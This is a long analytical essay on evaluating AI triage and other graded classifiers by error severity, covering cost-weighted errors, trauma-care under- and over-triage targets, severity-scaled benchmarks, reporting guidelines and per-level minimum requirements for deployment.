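Here mₖ is the share of all cases wrongly put below boundary k, fₖ is the share wrongly put above it, and uₖ and oₖ are the weights for the two errors. The table applies the formula to models X and Y, which had the same accuracy and mean absolute error on 1,000 cases.

| Boundary | Weight if too low | X: too low, too high | X: cost | Y: too low, too high | Y: cost |
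|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1 | 41, 60 | 101 | 33, 60 | 93 |
| 2–3 | 2 | 28, 41 | 97 | 28, 33 | 89 |
| 3–4 | 10 | 2, 28 | 48 | 18, 28 | 208 |
| **Total** | | | **246** | | **390** |

Y's weighted error total is now more than 50% higher than X's. Y misses 16 more emergencies, which adds 160 to its total, while its better results at the two lower boundaries subtract only 16.

Some cost matrices cannot be split into boundary weights this way. If sending an emergency patient home were 50 times as bad as sending them to a doctor tomorrow, no set of boundary weights could express that without also heavily penalizing other errors. The evaluator would then have to use the full matrix.

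### Targets in trauma care

The most direct way to set a weight is to ask doctors and patients how many needless trips they would accept to catch one more emergency. Outcome data can help, for example by showing how much a day's delay raises the risk of death. In practice, many fields have agreed on round numbers.

Trauma care has long treated the two errors differently. In *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2014), the American College of Surgeons set a goal of less than 5% under-triage but considered 25–35% over-triage acceptable, because under-triage can cause preventable deaths, while over-triage does patients little medical harm but wastes money and burdens the major trauma centers. The College made an exception for disasters, when too many lightly injured patients can reduce the survival of others.

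Those numbers are no longer in the College's standards. The current edition, the American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022, revised July 2025), requires trauma centers to review their under- and over-triage rates but sets no numerical target for either. *ACS clarifies requirements in 10 trauma center standards* (Fojut, 2025) reports that the July revision added the explicit mention of the two rates. *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) still gives the older figures as targets for ambulance crews, at most 5% under-triage and 35% over-triage. It also cites a review of actual performance that found 14–34% under-triage and 12–31% over-triage, so crews generally met the over-triage target but missed the under-triage target.

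Little research supports the targets. Davis, Dirks and colleagues (2017), in *Attempting to validate the overtriage/undertriage matrix at a Level I trauma center*, found no studies validating either the new range or the old one from 2006, when the College accepted up to 50% over-triage. Meeting the 5% goal could also be very expensive. According to *Undertriage of major trauma patients in the US emergency departments* (2014), more than a third of major trauma patients in US emergency departments were under-triaged, and the top two levels of trauma center would need 51.5% more capacity to take them all.

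Anyone who borrows these targets for an AI system has to check the denominator of each percentage. Davis and colleagues studied 7,031 patients at a California hospital and counted how often staff called the full trauma team. "Major injury" here means a score of at least 16 on the Injury Severity Score, a standard scale.

| | Major injury | Lesser injury |
|---|---|---|
| Full team called | 1,026 | 848 |
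| Full team not called | 1,256 | 3,901 |

The College's 2014 method calculates each rate from a row total. Of the patients for whom staff called the full team, 45% had lesser injuries, which is the over-triage rate. Of the rest, 24% had major injuries, which is the under-triage rate. Newgard and colleagues use the column totals instead, dividing over-triage by all patients with lesser injuries and under-triage by all patients with major ones. The same decisions would then give 18% over-triage and 55% under-triage. The hospital's over-triage rate is well above 35% by the College's method and well below it by Newgard's.

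The label was also a problem. Of the "under-triaged" patients, 4% died, compared with 7% of those the method counted as correctly triaged. The under-triaged patients were also more stable on arrival and needed fewer operations than the patients with major injuries who got the full team. Davis and colleagues conclude that the injury score, which staff usually calculate after the patient has left, does not identify who needs the full team. A heavy weight on missed cases would have led this hospital to call the full team for many patients who did well without it.

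Even if the labels are sound, separate targets for missed injuries and needless transfers do not determine how many extra needless transfers a hospital should accept to avoid one more missed injury.

### Severity weights for translations, precedents and AI failures

Machine translation evaluation has explicit weights for errors of different severity. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), reviewers mark each error in a translation and grade its severity. A common scheme gives 1 point to a minor error, 5 to a major one and 25 to a critical one. Freitag and colleagues at Google (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, used 5 for major errors, 1 for most minor errors, 0.1 for minor punctuation errors and 25 for text too poor to count as a translation. They tried a range of weights for major errors and chose the combination that gave the most stable ranking of systems when they resampled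 the test set. A stable ranking is useful for comparing translation systems, but it is not evidence that a major error does five times as much harm as a minor one.

A severity scale can also treat all steps alike. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested whether language models can tell how a later court treated an earlier decision, which matters because a lawyer who relies on an overruled case may lose the argument. The paper numbered the possible treatments from 1 (a neutral citation) to 5 (invalidated) and measured the average distance between the model's answer and the correct one. On the harder version of the task, which had 16 fine-grained labels, accuracy and average distance favored different models.

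| Model, without examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Average severity error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 67.7% | 0.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.6% | 0.38 |

Gemini was wrong more often, but its errors were smaller. However, error size is measured here by mean absolute error on a five-level scale, which has the weaknesses described earlier. Reading an invalidated precedent as merely criticized counts as an error of 1, the same as reading a neutral citation as a sign of conflict between courts. Overlooking that a precedent has been invalidated also counts the same as discarding one that is still good. On the simpler version of the task, too, Gemini had the lowest average severity error of any model, but it recognized only 70% of the 30 invalidated precedents.

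Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, proposes weights for monitoring systems already in use. A critical failure counts 3, a high-severity one 2, a medium one 1 and a low one 0.5. Each use then gets a budget of weighted failures per 1,000 requests:

| Kind of use | Budget per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| Critical decisions, such as credit or medical triage | 1 |
| Customer service | 5 |
| Internal tools | 20 |
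| Experiments | 100 |

Setting a stricter limit for riskier uses is sensible, but a limit on failures across all requests protects a rare group very poorly unless that group also has its own limit. A medical triage system handling 100,000 requests a month could have 33 critical failures and stay within its limit. If about 0.05% of those requests came from people with suicidal thoughts, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT messages, there would be about 50 such requests, and the system could mishandle two-thirds of them without exceeding the limit.

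The paper's example contains an error that changes the system's status. A credit system with 100,000 requests has one critical and one high-severity failure, for a weighted total of 5. The table lists this as 50% of the budget, a "warning", but Bajaj's formula gives 5%, which counts as healthy. The budget also includes only failures that someone has noticed. Bajaj classifies 53% of 36 public incidents as silent, meaning no alarm went off and people discovered them later through audits, complaints or manual reviews.

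### Net benefit over a range of weights

Decision curve analysis avoids committing to one weight. Vickers and Elkin introduced it in 2006 for medical prediction models, and it scores a yes/no decision by its net benefit:

net benefit = real alarms / N − (false alarms / N) × t / (1 − t)

N is the number of patients and t is the probability of an emergency at which a doctor would act. The fraction t / (1 − t) equals c_over / c_under, so at a threshold of 9%, about ten false alarms cancel out one caught emergency. A system that never raises the alarm has a net benefit of 0, so a system with a negative net benefit is worse than having no alarm. For a single boundary, net benefit ranks systems in the same order as expected cost, but researchers plot net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside the two simplest policies, raising the alarm for everyone and raising it for no one.

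The next table does the same with weighted errors, using recall and false alarm rates from the retest by Yamin and colleagues. ChatGPT Health had a recall of 48% and a false alarm rate of about 10%. The "cautious model" is hypothetical and combines the lowest recall (94%) and the highest false alarm rate (28%) among the later models. Totals are per 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have emergencies, and each false alarm counts as 1.

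| Cost of a missed emergency | Never alarm | ChatGPT Health | Cautious model | Always alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 150 | 280 | 980 |
| 10 | 200 | 202 | 286 | 980 |
| 20 | 400 | 306 | 298 | 980 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 618 | 334 | 980 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 1,138 | 394 | 980 |

At a weight of 10, ChatGPT Health does about as well as a system that never sends anyone to the emergency department. The cautious model does better than ChatGPT Health above a weight of about 19. A model that combined the best figures among the later models, 100% and 12%, would have a weighted error total of 118 at every weight in the table and do better than ChatGPT Health at any weight above 2.

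The weight at which the cautious model overtakes ChatGPT Health depends on how common emergencies are. In the retest, where one case in nine was an emergency, that weight would be about 3. An evaluator who calculates weighted errors on a test set with many severe cases, without correcting for their real prevalence, will therefore favor systems that raise too many alarms.

### Publishing the severity of errors

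Evaluators can also let readers choose the weights by publishing how many errors a system makes at each severity. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) proposes something close to this for factual questions. The benchmark has 10,000 questions, and each answer gets a score from 0 (correct) to 4 in steps of 0.5. For example, a wrong middle name scores 1 and an invented court case scores 4. Wang tested 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

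The paper summarizes each model's errors with a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

log₁₀(number of errors of severity m or more) = a − b × m

With a slope b of 1, errors become ten times rarer with each one-point increase in severity. With a slope of 0.5, they become only about three times rarer, so severe errors make up more of the total. Using human-consensus scores, Wang compared all 210 pairs of models and found 85 with error rates within five percentage points of each other but non-overlapping confidence intervals for b. With scores from language-model judges, there were 31 such pairs.

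The paper's main example is less convincing than the count. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both answered 58.6% of questions incorrectly. Their slopes, 0.66 and 1.12, suggest that DeepSeek's errors are more dangerous, but the expected number of errors per million questions, calculated from the judges' scores, does not support this.

| Severity | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 or more | 69,424 | 99,975 |
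| 2.5 or more | 11,028 | 18,291 |
| 3.0 or more | 4,261 | 4,260 |
| 3.5 or more | 501 | 752 |

DeepSeek makes about as many errors of severity 3 or more as Ministral, and fewer at the other cut-offs. The slopes are misleading because the method sets a different starting point for each model. In the full results, DeepSeek's slope covers all errors from severity 0.5 up, while Ministral's covers only those from 2.5 up. When Wang used the same starting point for every model, between 2 and 38 pairs differed on the judges' scores, depending on where the fit began.

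Several of the checks that Wang had registered in advance also failed:

| Check | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which models make the most severe errors on hard questions, from their errors on easy ones (rank correlation) | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Share of models whose predicted number of severe errors was within a factor of 1.5 | 65% | 19% |
| Same ranking of models with a 7-point scale (rank correlation) | above 0.85 | 0.43 |
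| Same ranking with a 5-level scale | above 0.85 | 0.16 |
| Same ranking after correcting for judges' exaggeration | above 0.85 | 0.847 |

The failures on coarser scales matter most here because triage and content rating usually have three to five levels. The slope is evidently too fragile for such scales.

The judges were also unreliable. Two language-model judges had an intraclass correlation of 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement, and their averaged score had a reliability of 0.55. Three human experts who scored 519 answers were more consistent, with a reliability of 0.66 for one rater and 0.85 for the average of three. Of the answers that the judges scored 2.5 or higher in a 100-answer pilot, a human rater considered only 18% that severe. The counts per million are therefore probably several times too high, although the models' ranking would not change if all their counts were inflated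 equally.

These problems don't undermine the underlying idea, because plain counts support it without the slope. When Wang compared the number of errors of severity 3 or more, 58 pairs of models with similar error rates differed significantly. Some models with fewer errors overall had a far higher number of severe errors. Gemma-3-4B was wrong on 39% of questions and Qwen3-Next-80B on 59%, but Gemma's expected number of errors at severity 3 or more was 19 times as high. That gap may be inflated, because the second judge often failed on answers from small models, leaving a single judge's extreme scores uncorrected. A table of counts also lets readers apply their own weights to each severity level, which a slope doesn't allow. The full confusion matrix does the same for systems that sort cases into levels.

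### Objections to weighting

The weights are value judgments. No experiment can establish that a missed emergency is exactly 10 times as bad as a wasted trip, and a patient who would lose a day's pay may weigh these errors differently from a hospital manager. But leaving out the weights is also a value judgment, because headline accuracy counts every error as equally bad, which hardly any doctor believes. When the weights are explicit, people can at least see them and dispute them.

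Developers could choose weights that make their own system look best. In the table above, ChatGPT Health does better than the cautious model at a weight of 10 and worse at 20, so a developer who had seen the results could justify either choice. Fixing the weight before the test helps, but publishing results for a wide range of weights, such as 5 to 100, helps more because readers can then look up the weight they consider appropriate.

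Sometimes the choice of weight doesn't affect which model comes out ahead. If one model catches more emergencies than another and raises no more false alarms, its weighted error is lower at every weight. Models X and Y come close to this. With the other weights fixed, X has the lower weighted error whenever the weight on a missed emergency is above 1, so a doctor who sets it at 3 and one who sets it at 300 would both choose X. Evaluators should look for such cases first, because they can be settled without an argument about values. They should also check that the difference between the models is larger than the sampling error, which it rarely is when the test has only a handful of severe cases.

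Doolittle's complaint about Finley's tornado forecasts is harder to answer, because enough success on mild cases can still offset failure on severe ones in a weighted average. Suppose a model Z misses 18 of the 20 emergencies, as Y does, but makes no errors at the two lower boundaries. Its accuracy is 95.4%, and with a weight of 10 for a missed emergency, its weighted error total is 208, lower than X's 246. X scores better only when the weight is above about 12. Raising the weight that far fixes this example, but a test set with fewer emergencies would need a higher weight. A separate minimum for recall on emergencies, which the next section covers, is more reliable.

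Heavy weights also increase recall by allowing more false alarms. At a weight of 1,000, sending everyone to the emergency department would produce a lower weighted error than using the cautious model, at 980 per 1,000 patients compared with about 1,474. Few people would accept that policy, which suggests that they do not really believe a weight of 1,000 is right. A good way to test whether a weight is reasonable is therefore to work out what policy it would lead to in extreme cases.

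A cost matrix gives every needless visit the same weight, even though the harm from each can grow as visits add up. The first of the evening may have little effect on a hospital, while the fiftieth may delay treatment for someone having a heart attack. The College's exception for disasters accounts for this. An evaluator can do so too by estimating how many alarms per day a system would generate and asking the hospital at what point it would run out of beds or staff.

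## Reporting results and deciding on deployment

If a developer publishes only an accuracy figure, a hospital cannot work out how many extra patients the system would send it. An adequate report is about a page long, and most of its contents can be calculated from the confusion matrix.

### What a report should contain

The full confusion matrix comes first. It should give counts, so that readers can see when a percentage rests on only 20 cases.

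Recall at each severity level needs a confidence interval. If the test repeats the same patient in several variants, the interval should be calculated by scenario. For Model Y, the invented system that caught 2 of 20 emergencies, the 95% confidence interval for emergency recall is 3% to 30% if those were 20 different patients.

Reports should show errors separately for each boundary and direction, because an under-classification rate over all cases can hide the same failures that accuracy does. In Zhou and Li's test on 300 patient messages, GPT-4o-mini had the lowest under-triage rate of any configuration, 5.3%, but it missed 10 of the 26 emergencies. Those 10 were most of its roughly 16 under-triaged messages, yet the overall rate was low because it also counted the 274 milder messages.

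The report should give the case mix in the test and the mix expected in use, so that readers can convert the results from one to the other. It should also say how the evaluator scored borderline cases. Linzmayer and colleagues handled this well by excluding 170 cases with two acceptable levels and 217 on which physicians disagreed too much from their accuracy figures, and analysing both groups separately. Among the cases their physicians labelled, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.863 for those with sufficient agreement and 0.041 for the ambiguous ones.

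The answer format includes the exact prompt, whether the system could ask questions, and how the evaluator combined repeated answers. Fraile Navarro and colleagues got their highest accuracy, 90.0%, in a single run after telling GPT-5.3 Instant to reason like a frontline clinician. The same model scored 81.7% with the original exam-style prompt. Linzmayer and colleagues asked each question five times and scored the most common answer, breaking ties in favor of the more urgent level. A user normally gets one answer, so the error rate in use may differ.

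The last item is the expected cost over a range of weights, so that readers can choose their own.

A specimen for model Y starts with the matrix.

| Reference level | Y: 1 | Y: 2 | Y: 3 | Y: 4 | Recall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (300 cases) | **240** | 60 | 0 | 0 | 80.0% (75–84%) |
| 2 (400 cases) | 33 | **334** | 33 | 0 | 83.5% (80–87%) |
| 3 (280 cases) | 0 | 28 | **224** | 28 | 80.0% (75–84%) |
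| 4 (20 cases) | 0 | 0 | 18 | **2** | 10.0% (3–30%) |

The remaining items fit in a second table. Its entries on patients, borderline cases and answer format are invented, like the test set.

| Item | Entry for model Y |
|---|---|
| Boundary 1–2 | 33 too low, 60 too high |
| Boundary 2–3 | 28 too low, 33 too high |
| Boundary 3–4 | 18 too low, 28 too high |
| Scenarios | 1,000 different patients, one answer each |
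| Case mix, levels 1 to 4 | 30%, 40%, 28%, 2%, as expected in use |
| Borderline cases | 60 more cases with two accepted levels, reported separately |
| Answer format | One message, choice of four levels, no questions to the patient |
| Weighted errors per 1,000 cases, if a missed emergency counts 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 | 300, 390, 570, 1,110 or 2,010 |

On the same weights, model X's total rises only from 236 to 426.

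### Which guidelines ask for results at each level

Zhang and colleagues make the clearest request in their clock-drawing audit. They want every evaluation of language-model raters to examine the ends of the scale, and they propose that evaluators break errors down by score, measure the slope and test alternative prompts. Zhou and Li argue that triage studies should measure recall on urgent cases, missed cases and the direction of errors. Those measures cover the top of the scale, and their paper also gives an F1 score for each of the four levels.

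Fraile Navarro and colleagues make five recommendations for consumer health tools:

- test both free-text and fixed-choice answers, and vary the wording of the question;
- separate the effect of the answer instructions from that of the case itself;
- report the direction of errors and how often the judges disagreed;
- treat cases with and without test results as different kinds of case;
- let the model ask questions, with scripted answers, before scoring its advice.

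These would fix real faults in the original triage test. But an evaluator could follow all five and still pool emergencies with sore throats.

The main checklist for studies of language models in health care also permits this. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 main items and 50 subitems. Several are similar to parts of the report described above. Researchers should describe the distribution of their data, explain how they handled imbalance, justify any classification thresholds, and relate their metrics to the task at deployment. For results, however, they need only report performance "according to pre-specified metrics", so a single number is enough if they specified accuracy in advance.

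Another guideline, DECIDE-AI, covers the first small trials in which a system influences real patients' care. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) lists 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Under the guideline, authors should report how they defined significant errors, how often these occurred, what caused them and how they could affect patients. They should also report results for any subgroups chosen in advance, and can decide whether to include severity levels among them.

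The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mentions disease severity but does not require results at each level. According to Healthcare IT News' *FDA finalizes AI-enabled medical device life cycle plan guidance*, an FDA official said that an earlier draft of the guidance considered performance by disease severity, race, ethnicity, gender, age and geography. A broader draft, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, has an appendix on validating performance and an example of a model card, a short summary of what a model does and how well. Its recommendations are nonbinding.

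### What HealthBench measures

Emergency referrals are one of seven themes in HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, and a language model checks which criteria a reply meets. The overall score compares the points earned with the maximum possible, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*.

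A score on HealthBench's emergency theme is different from recall on emergencies, because a reply can also earn points for qualities such as clear communication, and because the theme includes milder cases. In *MedPsy* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter medical model scored 81.67 on the theme and 74.00 overall, but neither number gives the share of emergencies that it sent to hospital. Linzmayer and colleagues gave 250 of the theme's conversations a single level on their four-level scale, and 62 of those were not emergencies. They also find HealthBench's own urgency labels too coarse to separate the milder levels from one another.

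One part of HealthBench could support a requirement for emergencies. *Medmarks* (2026) describes a subset of 3,671 conversations with 34 standard criteria, which several physicians validated for critical behaviors such as emergency referral. But users may never look at this detail, because the breakdown by theme is off by default in the version described in UK Government BEIS's *HealthBench*.

HealthBench also has a worst-of-n score. The evaluator collects n answers to the same question, keeps the lowest score, and averages these scores over all questions. TechRound reports that with 16 answers the worst score could be a third below the average. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) used a similar measure on 60 cases with 10 answers each. Scores fell by about a third for MedGPT, a specialised medical model, and by two-thirds for Gemini-2.5 and Qwen3-235B.

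The worst-of-16 score measures inconsistency, which matters to a patient who asks only once, but it can miss a consistent failure on one severity level. Suppose each answer is either right or wrong. A system with an independent 5% chance of error on every answer has a worst-of-16 score of 0.95¹⁶, or 44%. A second system always answers 95% of the questions correctly and always misses the other 5%, all of them emergencies. Its worst-of-16 score is 95%, the same as its average.

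### A single average or separate minimums

Developers often combine several measures into one score and pick the system with the highest score. Lansiaux (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments*, did this to compare three models and the triage nurses at a hospital in Lille. The composite adds standardized mean absolute error, root mean square error, weighted kappa and rank correlation. Each measure averages over every patient, and only 4 of the 657 were at the most urgent level, so missing all of them would hardly have changed the ranking. Lansiaux acknowledges that four cases are too few to judge the risk of under-triage.

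Similar averages can also hide large differences in harm. In *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 67.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 66.8%. But 27.0% of Claude's responses contained unsafe advice or left out something needed for safety, compared with 47.5% of GPT-5.4's. Gemini 3 Flash scored 64.7%, below GPT-5.4, but its harm rate was also lower, at 32.6%.

A separate minimum is a requirement on one level or boundary that good results elsewhere cannot offset. The table applies both approaches to model X and to model Z, which misses 18 of 20 emergencies but makes no errors at the two lower boundaries. The requirements are invented.

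| Requirement | Model X | Model Z |
|---|---|---|
| **Single average:** accuracy of at least 90% | 80.0%, fails | 95.4%, passes |
| **Separate minimum:** at least 85% of emergencies caught | 90.0%, passes | 10.0%, fails |
| **Separate limit:** false alarms in at most 5% of other cases | 2.9%, passes | 2.9%, passes |

A hospital that used the average would deploy Z and reject X.

### How to set the minimums

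A minimum for emergencies always needs a limit on false alarms alongside it. Beyond these two requirements, evaluators should add others only at boundaries where an error does serious harm, because each one gives a good system another chance to fail by bad luck. A system with a 95% chance of passing each of four independent requirements has only an 81% chance of passing them all.

*KlinikeBench* (2026) shows how strict a long list of requirements can be. The benchmark tests models on clinical tasks, and a model passes a task only if it meets every criterion, including asking certain questions and using the required tools. Claude Opus 5 made the right diagnosis in 90.7% of tasks but passed 29.4%, the best result of 31 models. The average model was right on 73.6% of diagnoses and passed 13.4% of tasks. Such a strict score is useful for finding weaknesses, but as a condition for deployment it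 would treat a missed question about a mild illness the same as a missed emergency.

The evaluator should apply each minimum to the lower end of the confidence interval. Model X caught 18 of 20 emergencies, but that result shows with 95% confidence only that its true recall is above about 72%. Showing a recall above 85% with the same two misses would have required testing it on 40 emergencies. The evaluator also has to set the minimums before testing, or a developer can place them just below the results.

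When several systems meet all the separate minimum targets, expected cost is a good way to choose between them. If the targets were the only test, a developer could tune a triage system to only just meet each one, as Australia's weather forecasters could with their yearly targets. Ranking the systems by expected cost gives the developer a reason to improve further.

### Comparing a system with current practice

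A minimum recall of 85% for emergencies may be too low if nurses already catch 95% of them, and too high if they catch 70%. The fairest way to compare the system with the people who now do the work is to give both the same patients and information, then measure their recall at each boundary.

In the Lille study, nurses agreed with a panel of senior emergency physicians on 30.3% of patients, while the leading AI model agreed on 90.0%. But the nurses had worked under time pressure, and the physicians had read the whole transcript of each triage interview. The model's figure also appears to include its training cases. It got all 526 of those right and about half of the 131 validation cases, which gives 90.0% overall. For new patients, about 50% is a better estimate.

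The nurses' figure is also doubtful. Lansiaux reports that nurses were within one level of the panel for 49.8% of patients, so they were off by more than one level for about half. But a separate check in the same paper found a difference that large in only 47 of 657 cases, so the two figures cannot both be right. Lansiaux does not recommend deployment because the validation results were poor, urgent cases were scarce and the study covered only 0.9% of visits.

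Evaluators should compare a consumer chatbot with what its users would otherwise do. Some would call a nurse or a doctor, others would search the web, and some would wait. A tool that catches 80% of emergencies helps people who would have waited, but it may harm those who would have called a nurse if nurses catch 95%. Evaluators therefore need to know which of these alternatives the tool replaces.

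### Sending uncertain cases to a person

A system that fails a minimum may still be useful if it decides only the clear cases and passes the rest to a person. The costs of the two errors determine which cases to pass on. Let a missed emergency cost 10, a needless trip 1 and a nurse's review 0.2, and let p be the probability of an emergency. Keeping the patient out of hospital has an expected cost of 10p, and sending them has one of 1 − p. If the nurse is always right, review is the cheapest choice when

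0.2 < 10p and 0.2 < 1 − p

so the nurse should see every patient whose chance of an emergency is between 2% and 80%.

Nurses also make mistakes. If the nurse misses a tenth of emergencies, the expected loss from review is 0.2 + p, and the range of p in which review is the best choice shrinks to between about 2% and 40%. Above 40%, sending the patient straight to hospital is better than risking a mistaken reassurance.

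The method depends on good probabilities. ChatGPT Health's stated confidence was almost the same for right and wrong answers, so a rule based on it would have passed the wrong patients to a person for review. Zhou and Li instead tried using agreement between two models. The system accepted a level if both models chose it, and otherwise a person decided. Across five pairs of models, people would have had to review 32–43% of messages.

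The accepted answers were correct only 54–60% of the time. Even if human reviewers made no mistakes, the pair of models that sent them the most messages would still leave about a quarter of all messages at the wrong level. When two models agreed on self-care, they were usually right, but when they agreed on review within 24–48 hours, they were right only about a quarter of the time.

Zhou and Li suggest that a future system might accept agreed self-care answers, with audits, while people handle everything urgent. This is sensible, but it makes the self-care answers the most critical. Self-care is the lowest level, so every wrong self-care answer is an under-classification, and no nurse would see it. None of the four leading models classified any of the 26 emergencies as self-care. Zhou and Li's bootstrap interval for this result is 0% to 0%, which is far too optimistic, because the upper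 bound for no misses in 26 cases is about 11%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest using language models to screen clock drawings before a person or a trained vision model gives the final score. If only suspected cases go forward, the screening step needs its own minimum sensitivity, because nobody will review the drawings it passes as normal. In their test, GPT-5 would have passed 12% of the impaired drawings as normal. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have passed almost none, but it also flagged most of the normal drawings, so screening with it would save little work.

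### Objections to strict requirements on severe cases

Severe cases may be a tiny part of actual use, as a peer reviewer of the ChatGPT Health study suspected, but a heavily used tool can still receive many of them. If 0.5% of 100,000 daily messages describe emergencies, the tool receives 500 such messages a day. A developer could still fairly object to a test that decides deployment based on 2% of the tool's work.

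There is also evidence that people do write about emergencies online. Linzmayer and colleagues had emergency physicians rate 362 messages from Reddit's AskDocs forum, and the physicians agreed that 42 of the writers (12%) should go to the emergency department immediately. The messages came from earlier research on ranking patients by urgency, so the share in ordinary posts may be lower. The objection does hold for a tool that receives only patients a nurse has already screened. For such a tool, the evaluator should set the minimum at the most serious boundary the tool will encounter.

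The risk of too many alarms is harder to dismiss. Needless visits crowd emergency departments, and people who have had several false alarms may ignore the next one. In the test by Linzmayer and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini had similar accuracy, at 79.3% and 78.0%. Gemini rated 2.5% of cases too low and 18.2% too high, while GPT-5-mini rated 16.5% too low and 5.5% too high. A minimum standard for emergencies alone would favor Gemini without accounting for its extra alarms.

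Alarm fatigue can reduce the number of emergencies that reach hospital. Suppose one system catches 95% of emergencies but raises so many alarms that only 60% of users follow its advice. Another catches 85%, and 80% of users follow it. The first gets 57% of emergencies to hospital and the second 68%. The limit on false alarms deals with part of this problem. The rest requires a trial with real users, because a test on written cases cannot measure whether people follow the advice. If no setting of a system meets both the minimum and the limit, the system cannot separate emergencies from milder cases well enough to work alone.

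Strict minimums may also keep out a system that is better than current practice. If current practice catches 70% of emergencies and a new system catches 80% with no more false alarms, rejecting it for missing a 90% minimum means 10 more missed emergencies in every 100. In that situation, the minimum should be current performance at the same boundary, and 90% can be a goal for later versions.

That concession applies only if the system is better at the emergency boundary. A higher average doesn't show that, as model Z shows, and neither does a comparison in which the system had more information than the nurses. When the evidence is promising but limited, a small trial in which clinicians check every recommendation is a better next step than a ban or a full launch. The trial can add severe cases to the data while clinicians are there to catch the system's misses.
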